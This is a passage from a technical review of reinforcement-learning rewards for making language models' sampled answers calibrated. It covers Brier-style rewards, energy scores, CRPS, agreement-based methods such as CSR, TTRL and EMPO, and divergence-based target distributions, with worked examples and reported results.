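Becoming certain is appropriate if the policy has learned something real, such as how to notice the subtle condition that changes the answer in 30% of otherwise similar problems in one of Fan's examples. But a model could also become certain by memorising the wording of each training problem. The training score improves equally in both cases, but the certainty carries over correctly to new problems only in the first. A model that has memorised its training set has a Brier score of zero on it, which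 doesn't indicate how the model will spread its answers on other problems.

Antunes and colleagues trained a small model with two strictly proper scores, but its probabilities were not calibrated on new questions. The model routes documents through organisation charts, and its training used the log score plus, for choices among options, the Brier score. On held-out synthetic material, its average confidence on those choices was 0.865 but its accuracy was 0.678, and its calibration error was 0.188. A temperature fitted on separate validation data reduced the calibration error to 0.033 but made the log score worse on public datasets, in one case raising it from 0.123 to 0.232. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of memorisation from that of other differences between training and test material.

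Pretraining has the same limit, since each passage of text also has only one next word. But pretraining usually makes few passes over a huge amount of text, so the model has less chance to memorise it, while reinforcement learning often reuses a few thousand questions many times. Anyone using the c − p reward should therefore measure calibration on held-out questions during training and stop when it gets worse, even if the training score is still improving.

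The limit is weaker when the same input can have different outcomes. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) trains partly on what happened after an action in a random environment, and uses the expected value of 2p(outcome) − Σp², which is 1 minus the Brier score. If a situation recurs with different outcomes, even a model that has memorised it scores best by reporting how often each outcome occurred. Questions with several annotators can serve the same purpose. Most mathematics and trivia datasets have neither varying outcomes nor several annotators per question.

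### Experiments with a list of options

*SanSi* provides the clearest test of the c − p reward so far. Its model chooses among options listed in the prompt and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. This makes p(a) exact, so the method doesn't need answer classes or agreement rates. The model runs the same 24 layers up to eight times and returns probabilities after each pass.

Two versions of the model began with the same 200 steps of supervised training. One then continued with the supervised loss, the log score plus the Brier score. The other sampled 32 answers per question from its own probabilities after each pass, rewarded each with c − p, and used the group's average reward as the baseline. Its training used no KL penalty and did not divide by the standard deviation. Both were tested on 10,027 questions from 59 sources, with three training runs each.

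| | Supervised loss | c − p reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| AUROC, evidence present against missing | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Firm answers to unanswerable questions | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The accuracy difference was within the noise. The sampled reward gave a lower calibration error in all three runs, though the gap was only 0.006 in one of them. Models trained with it were slightly worse at detecting when the prompt lacked the evidence needed to answer, and about as good at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

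These results don't establish that sampling improves calibration, because the two versions also had different objectives. The supervised loss includes the log score, which the c − p reward omits. A third version, trained with the same supervised recipe but on the log score alone, had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.093 for both scores and 0.076 for mostly the Brier score. This suggests that the choice of score explains at least part of the difference. A supervised run on the Brier score alone would settle whether sampling also helps.

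The experiment also had favourable conditions. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 questions, drawn from a set of 12,800, so the model saw each question little more than once and had few chances to memorise. Some questions had no single right answer. For these, c was 1 divided by the number of options when the evidence was missing, and the share of annotators who chose the given option when a crowd had labelled the question. *SanSi* compares the reward with supervised training, not with plain correctness, so it doesn't measure how much overconfidence the subtraction prevents.

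Matching supervised training is still a useful result, because the model learned from the outcomes of its own choices. Antunes and colleagues argue that if the options are listed and the right one is known, a trainer can compute the gradient of the Brier score directly. Sampling reaches the same optimum but adds noise. They reserve reinforcement learning for cases where only the outcome of the chosen action is visible. For example, an office that sends a court document to the wrong unit learns that the unit was wrong but not which unit was right.

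That argument seems correct for typed decisions, and other work on these models suggests that the noise matters. Laya, an open model, adds random noise to its option scores and rewards the resulting distribution with a proper score, alongside a log loss. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) notes that the noisy reward term gradually dominates the log loss because the log loss keeps a fixed weight. *this-that-model-1.0* reduces the noise by computing a matching quantity with the exact probabilities and subtracting it from each draw's credit.

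Free-text reasoning is a different case. The trainer may know the right answer and still be unable to compute p(a), since that would mean adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that leads to it. Sampling is then the practical option. Fan reaches the same kind of objective from this direction. In Fan's diagnostics, GRPO gained by concentrating the answer distribution and pushed out some correct answers in the process. Finer rewards for individual tokens or steps didn't help, because the problem was in the objective for the distribution of answers. (*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead applies the Brier score to a confidence that the model writes out.)

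### Scores that need only samples

Replacing p(a) with agreement is one case of a more general idea, which is to score a model from its samples without using their probabilities. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) needed to do this in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* because their model predicts one vector that stands for several tokens, so it has no list of possible outputs to assign probabilities to.

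The Brier score can be estimated from two samples. The estimate adds 1 for each sample that matches the right answer and subtracts 1 if the two samples match each other. Its expected value is 2p(correct) − Σp², because Σp² is the probability that two independent samples agree. Shao and colleagues used this to evaluate models, not to train them. Across checkpoints of ordinary language models, their metric had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss, so counting matches among samples ranked the checkpoints in nearly the same order as using the exact probabilities.

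For training they used the *energy score*, which replaces "same or different" with a distance. Let X and X′ be two independent samples from the model, y the right answer, and d the distance. Written as a penalty, the score is

2·E[d(X, y)] − E[d(X, X′)].

The first term penalises samples for being far from the right answer. The second gives credit for samples being far from each other, and without it the best strategy would be to give one answer every time. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance raised to a power α, the score is strictly proper for any α between 0 and 2, not including the endpoints. With N samples, an unbiased estimate is

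(2/N)·Σ d(xᵢ, y) − (1/(N(N − 1)))·Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different samples.

The Brier score is the special case where the distance d is 0 for two answers in the same class and 1 otherwise. The expected distance to the right answer is then 1 − p(correct), and the expected distance between samples is 1 − Σp². Substituting these gives 1 − 2p(correct) + Σp², the Brier score.

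The connection extends to the reward for a single rollout. Following half the gradient of the energy score downhill amounts to rewarding each rollout with

its average distance to the other rollouts − its distance to the right answer.

With the same-or-different distance, this becomes (1 − agreement) − (1 − c), which simplifies to c − agreement. The eight-rollout calculation was therefore already an energy-score reward.

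### Numeric answers

For single numbers with α = 1, half the energy score is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|.

Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, note that weather forecasters widely use this scoring rule to check forecasts and to train machine-learning models. It suits numerical answers because it gives more credit to answers that are closer to the correct one, whereas the Brier score treats 99 and 5,000 as equally wrong when the correct answer is 100.

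Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, built a reward from it. They sample twelve numeric answers per question and compute the negative CRPS of the whole set. They then remove one rollout, recompute, and reward that rollout with the difference it made. (Their formula includes each rollout's zero distance to itself, which slightly understates the spread.)

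Their example has a target of 5 and three rollouts: 3, 4 and 8. The table shows the reward calculations, with squared error for comparison.

| Rollout | Squared-error reward | Distance to others minus distance to target | Park and colleagues' reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 | 0.36 |

Squared error ranks 8 last by a wide margin. Under CRPS, 8 ties with 4 because 8 is the only rollout above the target, while 3 adds little beyond 4. Squared error also has the same defect as the correctness reward. The model gets the best expected score by giving the mean of its belief every time, and any spread around that mean makes the score worse.

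Park and colleagues tested the reward on a synthetic task and on five datasets of real measurements. For the real datasets, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In two of them, the model predicts a program's running time or memory use from its code, and in the other three it predicts a property of a molecule from its formula, written as text. The main calibration test checked whether 90% intervals built from the samples contained the true value 90% of the time. The gap from that target, averaged over the five datasets, was 0.03 with the CRPS reward, 0.15 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.42 with the squared-error reward.

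These differences are large, but the researchers computed them after rescaling the variance of every method's predictions. They show that the spread had a useful shape after correction, not that its raw width was right. Another measurement suggests that the raw spread was still too narrow. On the running-time dataset, the CRPS reward raised the share of questions whose rollouts fell on both sides of the true value from 37.7% to 53.6%. If the true value behaved like one more draw from the model's distribution, that share would be 11/13, or about 85%, with twelve rollouts per question. The reward therefore closed only about a third of the gap.

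Accuracy also improved, contrary to what the running example suggests. On running times, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose to 0.66, from 0.60 with squared error and 0.61 with supervised fine-tuning. On one molecular dataset the typical error fell from 0.822 to 0.776, but on another the improvement was too small to be significant. Accuracy probably improved because the final prediction is the average of 32 samples, so errors above and below the target partly cancel. Simply encouraging variety by adding an entropy bonus to the squared-error reward worked less well, lowering the rank correlation to 0.52.

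Park and colleagues acknowledge that the one-answer limit applies here as well. A molecule has one measured solubility, so a model gets the best possible CRPS on a training example by giving that number every time. They describe the reward as changing how training proceeds but not the optimum it leads to. On the program datasets, training ran for up to 300 steps of 256 prompts, drawn from 6,000 examples, so the model could have seen each example about thirteen times. They kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which offers some protection against memorisation.

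Knowing that a score is strictly proper is also little help in predicting which mistakes an imperfect model will make. Raeth and Ludwig used the energy score to train a small generative model on data with two clusters, where the cluster that was worse to miss held 40% of the probability. The model consistently gave that cluster too little probability. Adding a penalty for the resulting bad decisions to the loss moved its share closer to 40%. The equivalent failure in a language model would be finding the right candidate answers but getting their frequencies wrong.

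### What a distance between texts would need

One could also apply the energy score to free text by converting each answer to an embedding (a vector meant to represent its meaning) and measuring the distances between vectors. This would avoid sorting answers into classes and give partial credit for answers that are nearly right, but the distance would have to meet several conditions.

The distance should be zero between answers that mean the same thing and clearly above zero between answers that conflict. If paraphrases are some distance apart, the score also penalises differences in wording, and the model learns to copy the style of the reference answers. If an embedding puts "the drug is safe" very close to "the drug is not safe", the score gives the model almost no incentive to sample the two answers in the right proportions, although those proportions may be all that matters to the person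 asking.

The distance must also compare whole distributions, not only their averages. Squared distance compares only averages, so the energy score excludes α = 2. With α = 2, the score for numerical answers simplifies to 2(m − y)², where m is the mean of the samples. A policy that answers 1937 half the time and 1957 the other half would get the same score as one that always answers 1947. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, describe the same problem for embeddings. A model that averages the embeddings of its candidate tokens can produce the same vector from different probabilities. In their example, two predictions have identical squared errors, but their halved Brier scores are 0.27 and 0.57. They therefore applied the Brier score to the token probabilities.

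The same-or-different distance meets all these conditions as long as the answers are sorted into classes correctly. It gives no partial credit, so it loses information when some wrong answers are much better than others. But its errors are easy to inspect, since anyone can read two answers and check whether they belong in the same class. A distance of 0.31 between two embeddings is much harder to judge. For questions with short answers that a program can compare, there is little reason to use anything more elaborate.

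## Rewarding samples for agreeing when right and disagreeing when wrong

The c − p reward is lower for common answers, even when they are right. Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), Yu and colleagues' method, instead raises the reward for agreement when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. The goal is therefore the looser kind of match, in which samples agree on questions the model gets right and differ on the rest.

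### One update

The policy writes eight short answers to a question. A separate model, GPT-4.1 nano, judges whether each answer means the same as the reference answer, then whether the two answers in each of the 28 possible pairs agree. These judgments give each answer an agreement rate p. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 + λp, and a wrong one gets λ(1 − p). The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 along an S-shaped curve, passing 1 halfway through training. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean as usual.

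Suppose again that the eight rollouts give A six times, B once and C once. Each A rollout has an agreement rate of 0.714, and the other two have 0.

| Right answer | λ | Each A rollout | The B rollout | The C rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 1.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | 1.2 | 1.86 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
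| D | 1.2 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

If A is right, the policy moves toward A. If the right answer is D, which no rollout gave, the policy still learns to stop repeating A, as it does under c − p.

In the rows for B, the right answer gets the highest reward at λ = 0.8, but at λ = 1.2 the wrong answer C gets more than B. This happens because a lone right rollout gets nothing for agreement, while a lone wrong one gets the full 1.2 for disagreement. Yu and colleagues therefore start λ below 1, when isolated right answers are common, and let it pass 1 later in training, when they expect right answers to be common. But their finished Llama model was right in only 27% of its samples on the training dataset's held-out questions, so some right answers were probably still isolated.

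### The best policy under this reward

Yu and colleagues write the agreement part of the reward as a cross-entropy, which has the same form as the log score and so looks strictly proper. However, they apply it to one pair at a time, where agreement is either 0 or 1, and then average over the pairs. As their own decomposition shows, the result is a straight line in p. If an answer has a chance b of being right, its expected agreement reward is

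bp + (1 − b)(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 1 when b is above one half and at p = 0 when b is below it. A strictly proper score would be highest at p = b.

The paper doesn't derive the best policy for the full reward, but a short calculation gives it. The calculation ignores the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At λ = 1, a policy with answer frequencies q has an expected reward of

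1 + Σ (2b − 1)q².

(Training treats the agreement rate as a fixed number, as it does for c − p. At λ = 1 this halves the sum in the objective that the update follows, so the best policy is the same.)

An answer with a belief b below 0.5 contributes a negative term, which the policy can shrink by spreading probability over many different answers. An answer with a belief above 0.5 contributes a positive term, which is largest when the policy always gives that answer. Always giving one answer earns 2b, while scattering over many wrong answers earns about 1. The best policy therefore always gives one answer if its b is above 0.5, and scatters if no answer's b is that high.

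| Policy | Reward if the belief is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Reward if the belief is 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the likeliest answer | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Frequencies equal to the belief | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Scatter over many wrong answers | about 1 | about 1 |

Neither optimum matches the belief. With the first belief, the policy always answers A and is as overconfident as under a plain correctness reward. With the second, the policy never gives any of the three candidates, one of which must be right, and instead gives answers that the belief rules out. A real policy has a limited number of wrong answers to choose from. With twenty, the best mixture would still give A 16% of the time, but a single sample would be right only 12% of the time, compared with 40% for always answering A.

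Always giving one answer earns a higher expected reward than scattering answers when b exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.44 at the start of training and 0.55 at the end.

If we remove the correctness reward and keep only the agreement part, always giving one answer earns b, and scattering over wrong answers still earns about 1. A policy that isn't certain then does best by being wrong. Yu and colleagues approach this through the group average. If a fraction α of the rollouts is right, the average agreement reward is

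α × (agreement rate of right rollouts) + (1 − α) × (1 − agreement rate of wrong rollouts).

When α is near 0, this reward favours varied wrong answers, and when α is near 1, it favours collapse onto one answer. They conclude that neither case directly rewards switching from a wrong answer to a right one. They also note that if one rollout is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways, the right one earns 0 and the others earn 1.

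Their experiment confirms this. When they trained Llama on the agreement part alone, its accuracy fell from 0.19 to about 0.03 within 2,000 questions. Its AUROC then swung between 0.84 and 0.99, because so few questions still counted as right. A model can therefore score very well on discrimination by getting almost every question wrong, so any AUROC in this area should be reported with accuracy.

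### Results against other training

For the main experiments, Yu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models had to answer from memory. Each model saw each question once, which limited memorisation. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MS MARCO (web-search questions).

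The comparison models include the untrained originals and models trained on correctness alone. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt train a model to state its confidence. For all other models, confidence is exp(−semantic entropy) over 16 samples. The table shows averages over the four test sets, and each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC in that order.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
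| None | 0.416 / 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.332 / 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.429 / 0.201 / 0.743 |
| Correctness only | 0.449 / 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.338 / 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.443 / 0.206 / 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.388 / 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.332 / 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.291 / 0.133 / 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.405 / 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.356 / 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.410 / 0.184 / 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.430 / 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.329 / 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.443 / 0.130 / 0.805 |

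CSR has the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC for all three models. Its gains over correctness-only training are large, and average accuracy is at most 0.02 lower. The loss is bigger on HotpotQA itself, where correctness-only training raised Llama's accuracy from 0.188 to 0.308 and CSR raised it to 0.270. The paper has no error bars, because repeating every run would have required too many resources. Their absence matters most for Mistral, where CSR and Rewarding Doubt are practically tied on calibration and discrimination. The two methods differ a lot in accuracy, partly because the Rewarding Doubt model declined to answer 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions.

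The trained models stopped well short of the all-or-nothing optimum. On MS MARCO, for example, Qwen's accuracy rose steadily with its confidence instead of jumping at one point. CSR's good calibration therefore comes from where training stopped, since the reward's optimum isn't calibrated. A plausible explanation is that the models began overconfident and were wrong on most HotpotQA questions, so scattering their wrong answers brought confidence closer to accuracy. More training within the single pass didn't undo this. Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA fell from about 0.29 after 1,000 questions to 0.13 after 4,000, then slowly to 0.115. Keeping λ constant at 1 instead of using the schedule made little difference, with a final ECE of 0.118.

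The one sign of the predicted tradeoff came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The original weights lowered its ECE further but also reduced its accuracy, so Yu and colleagues used weights from 0.5 to 0.7 instead, which put the threshold for abandoning an answer between 0.33 and 0.41. With these weights, average ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.149 and AUROC rose from 0.759 to 0.827, with accuracy slightly above the untrained model's. For Qwen3-32B, they kept the original weights, and ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.130 while AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.831.

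CSR's benefit over correctness-only training nearly disappeared when the prompt contained passages with the needed facts. The researchers retrained Qwen in this setting and tested it on HotpotQA and two other datasets that require combining facts. The average ECE was 0.085 for CSR and 0.094 for correctness-only training, and the AUROCs were 0.789 and 0.780. CSR therefore seems to help mostly when models must recall facts from memory, where these models often produce a plausible name without knowing the answer.

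### Other ways of reading the samples

To check whether CSR had only fitted the models to one confidence formula, Yu and colleagues applied four others to the same samples. One weights answers by their probability, and the other three measure word overlap between answers instead of using a judge. CSR beat both the original models and correctness-only training in 23 of 24 comparisons of average ECE and AUROC.

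When the researchers fitted a classifier to predict correctness from the samples, the original Llama model had an ECE of 0.029 and the CSR model 0.031. Anyone with labelled questions can therefore get good calibration from the original model without reinforcement learning. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.750 on the original model's samples and 0.792 on CSR's, so better ranking is a stronger argument for CSR than calibration.

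Better ranking should help a system that answers only when it is confident. The researchers ranked the questions by confidence, measured accuracy on the questions above each possible cut-off, and averaged the results. CSR scored 0.636 on Llama, 0.555 on Qwen and 0.639 on Mistral, compared with 0.622, 0.507 and 0.599 for correctness-only training. These gains are much smaller than one might expect from the AUROC figures.

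CSR also needs fewer samples. On HotpotQA, its AUROC on Llama stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 with 8, 16 or 32 samples, while the original model's rose from 0.69 with 8 to 0.74 with 32.

Judging adds computation. Each training question takes 8 judgments of correctness and 28 of agreement, or up to 360,000 calls for the whole run, and judging took a third of the time in a timed run. A deployed model no longer needs the correctness judgments, but with 16 samples it still needs 120 comparisons per question. Replacing the judge with a simple test of word overlap changed average ECE by no more than 0.01 and lowered average AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06. AUROC fell most on MS MARCO, where the drop reached 0.15 for Qwen, because the answers there are full sentences and paraphrases can share few words.

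### Sixteen samples against one answer

The comparison with stated confidence is less even than it looks in the table. Yu and colleagues scored RLCR and Rewarding Doubt on one greedy answer per question, produced by always taking the most likely next token. They scored the other models on 16 samples at temperature 0.7, which makes samples less varied than the temperature of 1 that defines output spread. RLCR was also at a disadvantage because its training prompts contained supporting passages and the main tests didn't.

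Sampling sixteen times doesn't necessarily use more tokens, since CSR's answers are short. On Qwen, all sixteen took 199 tokens including the prompt, against 641 for RLCR's single answer with its reasoning. The bigger difference is that, for the AUROC of the sampled models, a question counts as right only if at least 8 of the 16 samples are right. If those eight form one answer class, the confidence can't fall below 0.18, even if the other eight all differ. Any question with lower confidence is therefore almost certain to count as wrong, regardless of the model's knowledge.

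This scoring favours models that scatter their answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 6 times in 16 and ten different wrong answers once each. A majority vote would be right, but the AUROC calculation treats the question as wrong and credits the model for its low confidence of 0.12. The original and correctness-only models are scored the same way, so comparisons with them are fairer, but those comparisons still favour whichever model scatters its answers more. A cleaner test would compare each method's confidence with the correctness of the one answer it would show a user.

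### Is the disagreement manufactured?

Even if the measurement were perfect, one could still object that a model under CSR may scatter its answers because it is rewarded for scattering, not because its evidence is divided among them. For example, one question in the paper is who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric, and the right answer is Justice Harlan.

- The original Llama model answered George Carlin in 10 of 16 samples and divided the other six among three names. Its confidence was 0.35.
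- After correctness-only training, it answered George Carlin all 16 times, with a confidence of 1.
- After CSR, it answered George Carlin 5 times and gave ten other names, nine of them once each. Its confidence was 0.11.

All the names were wrong, so CSR's low confidence is the most useful of the three. But the ten other names probably don't represent ten serious candidates. If the original model's frequencies reflected its evidence at all, CSR partly erased that information.

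The reply is that the training aims to produce a useful warning, which a model can give only if it can tell which questions it will get wrong. The gains on datasets outside the training set suggest that the models did learn real differences between the questions they get right and those they get wrong. This reply works for a system that draws many samples and withholds an answer when they disagree, because nobody sees the invented names.

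CSR works less well for a person who asks once, because they get one of the scattered names with no sign that other samples would have differed. CSR also nearly eliminated refusals, the plainest warning available. The original Llama model refused to answer in 12.6% of its HotpotQA samples, mostly with phrases such as "I don't know", and CSR cut this to 0.1%. This is unsurprising because refusals all mean the same thing and count as wrong, so several refusals in one group receive less reward than several different guesses.

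The scatter also doesn't reliably show how likely each alternative is. A doctor choosing a second test might want to know that diagnosis B is three times as likely as C. If the policy sampled answers in proportion to its beliefs, the samples would show this, but CSR does not reward it for preserving the ratio. Agreement among samples is therefore better treated as a single score for the question than as a set of probabilities for the answers.

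### Rewarding agreement without checking the answer

CSR needs a reference answer for every training question, but a related group of methods needs none because it rewards agreement itself. The usual argument for these methods is that consistent answers are more often right, so making a model more consistent should make it more accurate. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) gives a reward of 1 to rollouts that match the group's most common answer and 0 to the others. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a softer version, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which gives each rollout a reward equal to the share of the group in its answer class.

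In the batch of six A, one B and one C, TTRL gives each A rollout 1 and the others 0. EMPO gives each A rollout 0.75 and the others 0.125. Neither reward depends on which answer is right. By the same steps as for c − p, EMPO's average update before GRPO's normalisation is

½ ∇ Σ p(a)²,

so training raises the probability that two samples agree. The update for c − p contains the same term with a minus sign. EMPO thus adds exactly what the Brier score subtracts to keep a policy from becoming overconfident.

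Accuracy can still improve a great deal. Zhang and colleagues used EMPO to raise the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with reference answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, while GRPO reached 54.5%. Semantic entropy fell steadily during training. To limit the reinforcement of confident mistakes, the researchers skipped questions whose samples already agreed strongly or were extremely scattered. These filters still let through questions on which a moderate majority of samples give the same wrong answer.

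*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes how a wrong majority answer can reinforce itself. Rewarding the answer makes it more common, and therefore more likely to win the next vote.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates majorities that are wrong by chance because the sample is small from those where the policy's most probable answer is itself wrong, and more samples correct only the first kind. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving no positive reward unless one answer is well ahead of the rest. This avoids rewarding weak majorities, but it would still reward a misconception that most samples share.

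In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that majority-vote training converges on the most common answer, right or wrong, if that answer stays the same and each update makes it more common. In their analysis, each round has a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. With a penalty strength of 1, an answer with a 40% share has a target of 64% in the first round. If the policy reached each target, the next two would be 83% and 93%. On the hundred indistinguishable questions, the policy would eventually always answer A, with full agreement and 60% accuracy.

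Their experiments show the same tendency. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting, the model at first performed as well as it did when trained with reference answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found. They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward that favors responses the model already gives high probability. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, and in the other three it changed whether the model's greedy answer was right.

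Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why these methods can still improve accuracy when many votes are wrong. A question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, because the update combines hundreds of questions. In their measurements, the errors from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while the useful parts of the update added up. Qwen3-4B-Base began with a wrong majority answer on 66 hard test problems, and after 20 steps of majority-vote training, its majority answer was right on 13 of them.

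Under this explanation, a wrong majority vote harms accuracy less than the single-question analysis implies, but low agreement among samples is still not a reliable warning that an answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues tracked the gap between the majority-vote reward and accuracy, which comes entirely from questions where the majority is wrong. The gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 under majority-vote training and stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 when they trained the same model with reference answers.

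## Training sampled frequencies toward a specified distribution

Rewards based on agreement push samples together or apart, but they don't set the proportions of different answers. A trainer who can specify the desired proportions can train toward them directly. The target might be to write a fifth of solutions in each of five languages, or to give answers A, B and C with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let t be an answer's target frequency and p the policy's probability of giving it.

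### Turning a divergence into a reward

A divergence D measures how far the policy's frequencies are from the targets. Training should lower D, but GRPO needs a number for each rollout. *MaD-RL*, which comes from Meta, gets that number by differentiating D. If every rollout with answer a earns r(a), the average REINFORCE update is

Σ r(a)·∇p(a).

The update that lowers D fastest is −Σ (∂D/∂p(a))·∇p(a). The two are equal if

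r(a) = −∂D/∂p(a).

A rollout's reward is therefore the rate at which D would fall if its answer became more frequent. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities sum to 1 and their gradients sum to 0. *MaD-RL* uses the constant that makes every reward zero once the frequencies match the target.

Forward KL, for example, is Σ t ln(t/p). Its derivative with respect to p is −t/p, so the reward is the negative of that, t/p, and subtracting 1 makes it zero at the target. The table gives the rewards derived this way for four divergences, using the eight rollouts that gave A six times, B once and C once. The targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the policy gives A too often and B too rarely. In the last row, m is the midpoint (t + p)/2.

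| Divergence | Reward | A (t = 0.6, p = 0.75) | B (t = 0.3, p = 0.125) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, ½ Σ (p − t)² | t − p | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Forward KL, Σ t ln(t/p) | t/p − 1 | −0.20 | 1.40 |
| Reverse KL, Σ p ln(p/t) | ln(t/p) | −0.22 | 0.88 |
| Jensen–Shannon, ½ Σ t ln(t/m) + ½ Σ p ln(p/m) | ½ ln(m/p) | −0.05 | 0.27 |

If the target puts all its probability on the one right answer, the first reward, t − p, becomes c − p, the reward behind the Brier score, and the second, t/p − 1, becomes the log score's reward minus a constant.

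The squared-error reward depends on the difference between t and p, while the other three depend only on their ratio. The policy outputs C with frequency 0.125 against a target of 0.1, the same ratio as for A. The three ratio-based rewards therefore penalise A and C equally, but squared error penalises A six times as much.

This matters most for answers that have become rare. Suppose an answer should appear 20% of the time but appears only 1% of the time. A rollout that gives it receives a credit of 0.19 under squared error, 1.2 under Jensen–Shannon, 3.0 under reverse KL and 19 under forward KL. Because only 1% of rollouts receive this credit, the average per rollout is about 0.002, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.19, respectively. As the answer gets rarer, the first three averages shrink toward zero, while the forward-KL average rises toward 0.2.

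The penalty for an answer with a target of zero is p under squared error, 0.35 under Jensen–Shannon and 1 under forward KL. It is infinite under reverse KL, so *MaD-RL* replaces the zero target with a small positive number.

### Equal shares for every answer

Group-aware policy optimization (GAPO), which Anschel and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the squared-error reward with a uniform target. With K valid answers, a rollout's reward is 1/K minus the fraction of rollouts in its group with the same answer. In the eight-rollout example, K is 3, so each A rollout receives −0.42 and the B and C rollouts receive 0.21 each.

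A uniform target is sensible for a request to name any ocean. On a question with one right answer, it pushes C from 12.5% toward a third of the samples, although the model's belief in C is only 10%. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the uniform target only among correct solutions, so the ordinary correctness reward still determines how often the policy is right. Its target therefore does not specify how much probability the wrong answers should have, which calibration depends on.

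### When many chains of reasoning reach one answer

In *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) study goals that depend only on how often the model gives each answer, combined with a KL penalty of strength β that keeps its distribution over full texts close to a reference policy's. If the model reasons before answering, computing the exact gradient would again require summing over every text that leads to each answer.

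They avoid the sum by turning the problem into a game. One player is the policy, and the other chooses a distribution q over answers. The idea is that any convex curve is the upper edge of the straight lines that touch it from below. Choosing q amounts to choosing one of those lines, and a straight-line goal simply gives each answer a fixed reward, here β ln q. The policy's best response is then

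policy(text) ∝ reference(text) × q(answer).

The probabilities of all texts with the same answer are multiplied by the same factor, so the different texts that reach A keep their relative frequencies. Mohri and colleagues prove that the game's equilibrium solves the original problem. In training, the players take turns. The algorithm computes q from the answers in a group, and GRPO then updates the policy with ln q as the reward.

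The policy doesn't generally end up with the distribution q, even though q is called the target. Suppose the reference policy already gives A, B and C with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a trainer fixes q at those same values. The policy's best response is proportional to the squares of those values, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. It therefore becomes overconfident even if q was a correct belief.

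To reach a chosen distribution, the reward also has to fall as an answer becomes more common. Targeted exploration, one of the options Mohri and colleagues list, uses the reward ln t − ln p, which is the reverse-KL reward in the table. The penalty for leaving the reference policy still keeps the frequencies short of the target. When the reward and the penalty have equal weight, a policy that starts at 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 with a target of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stops at about 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11.

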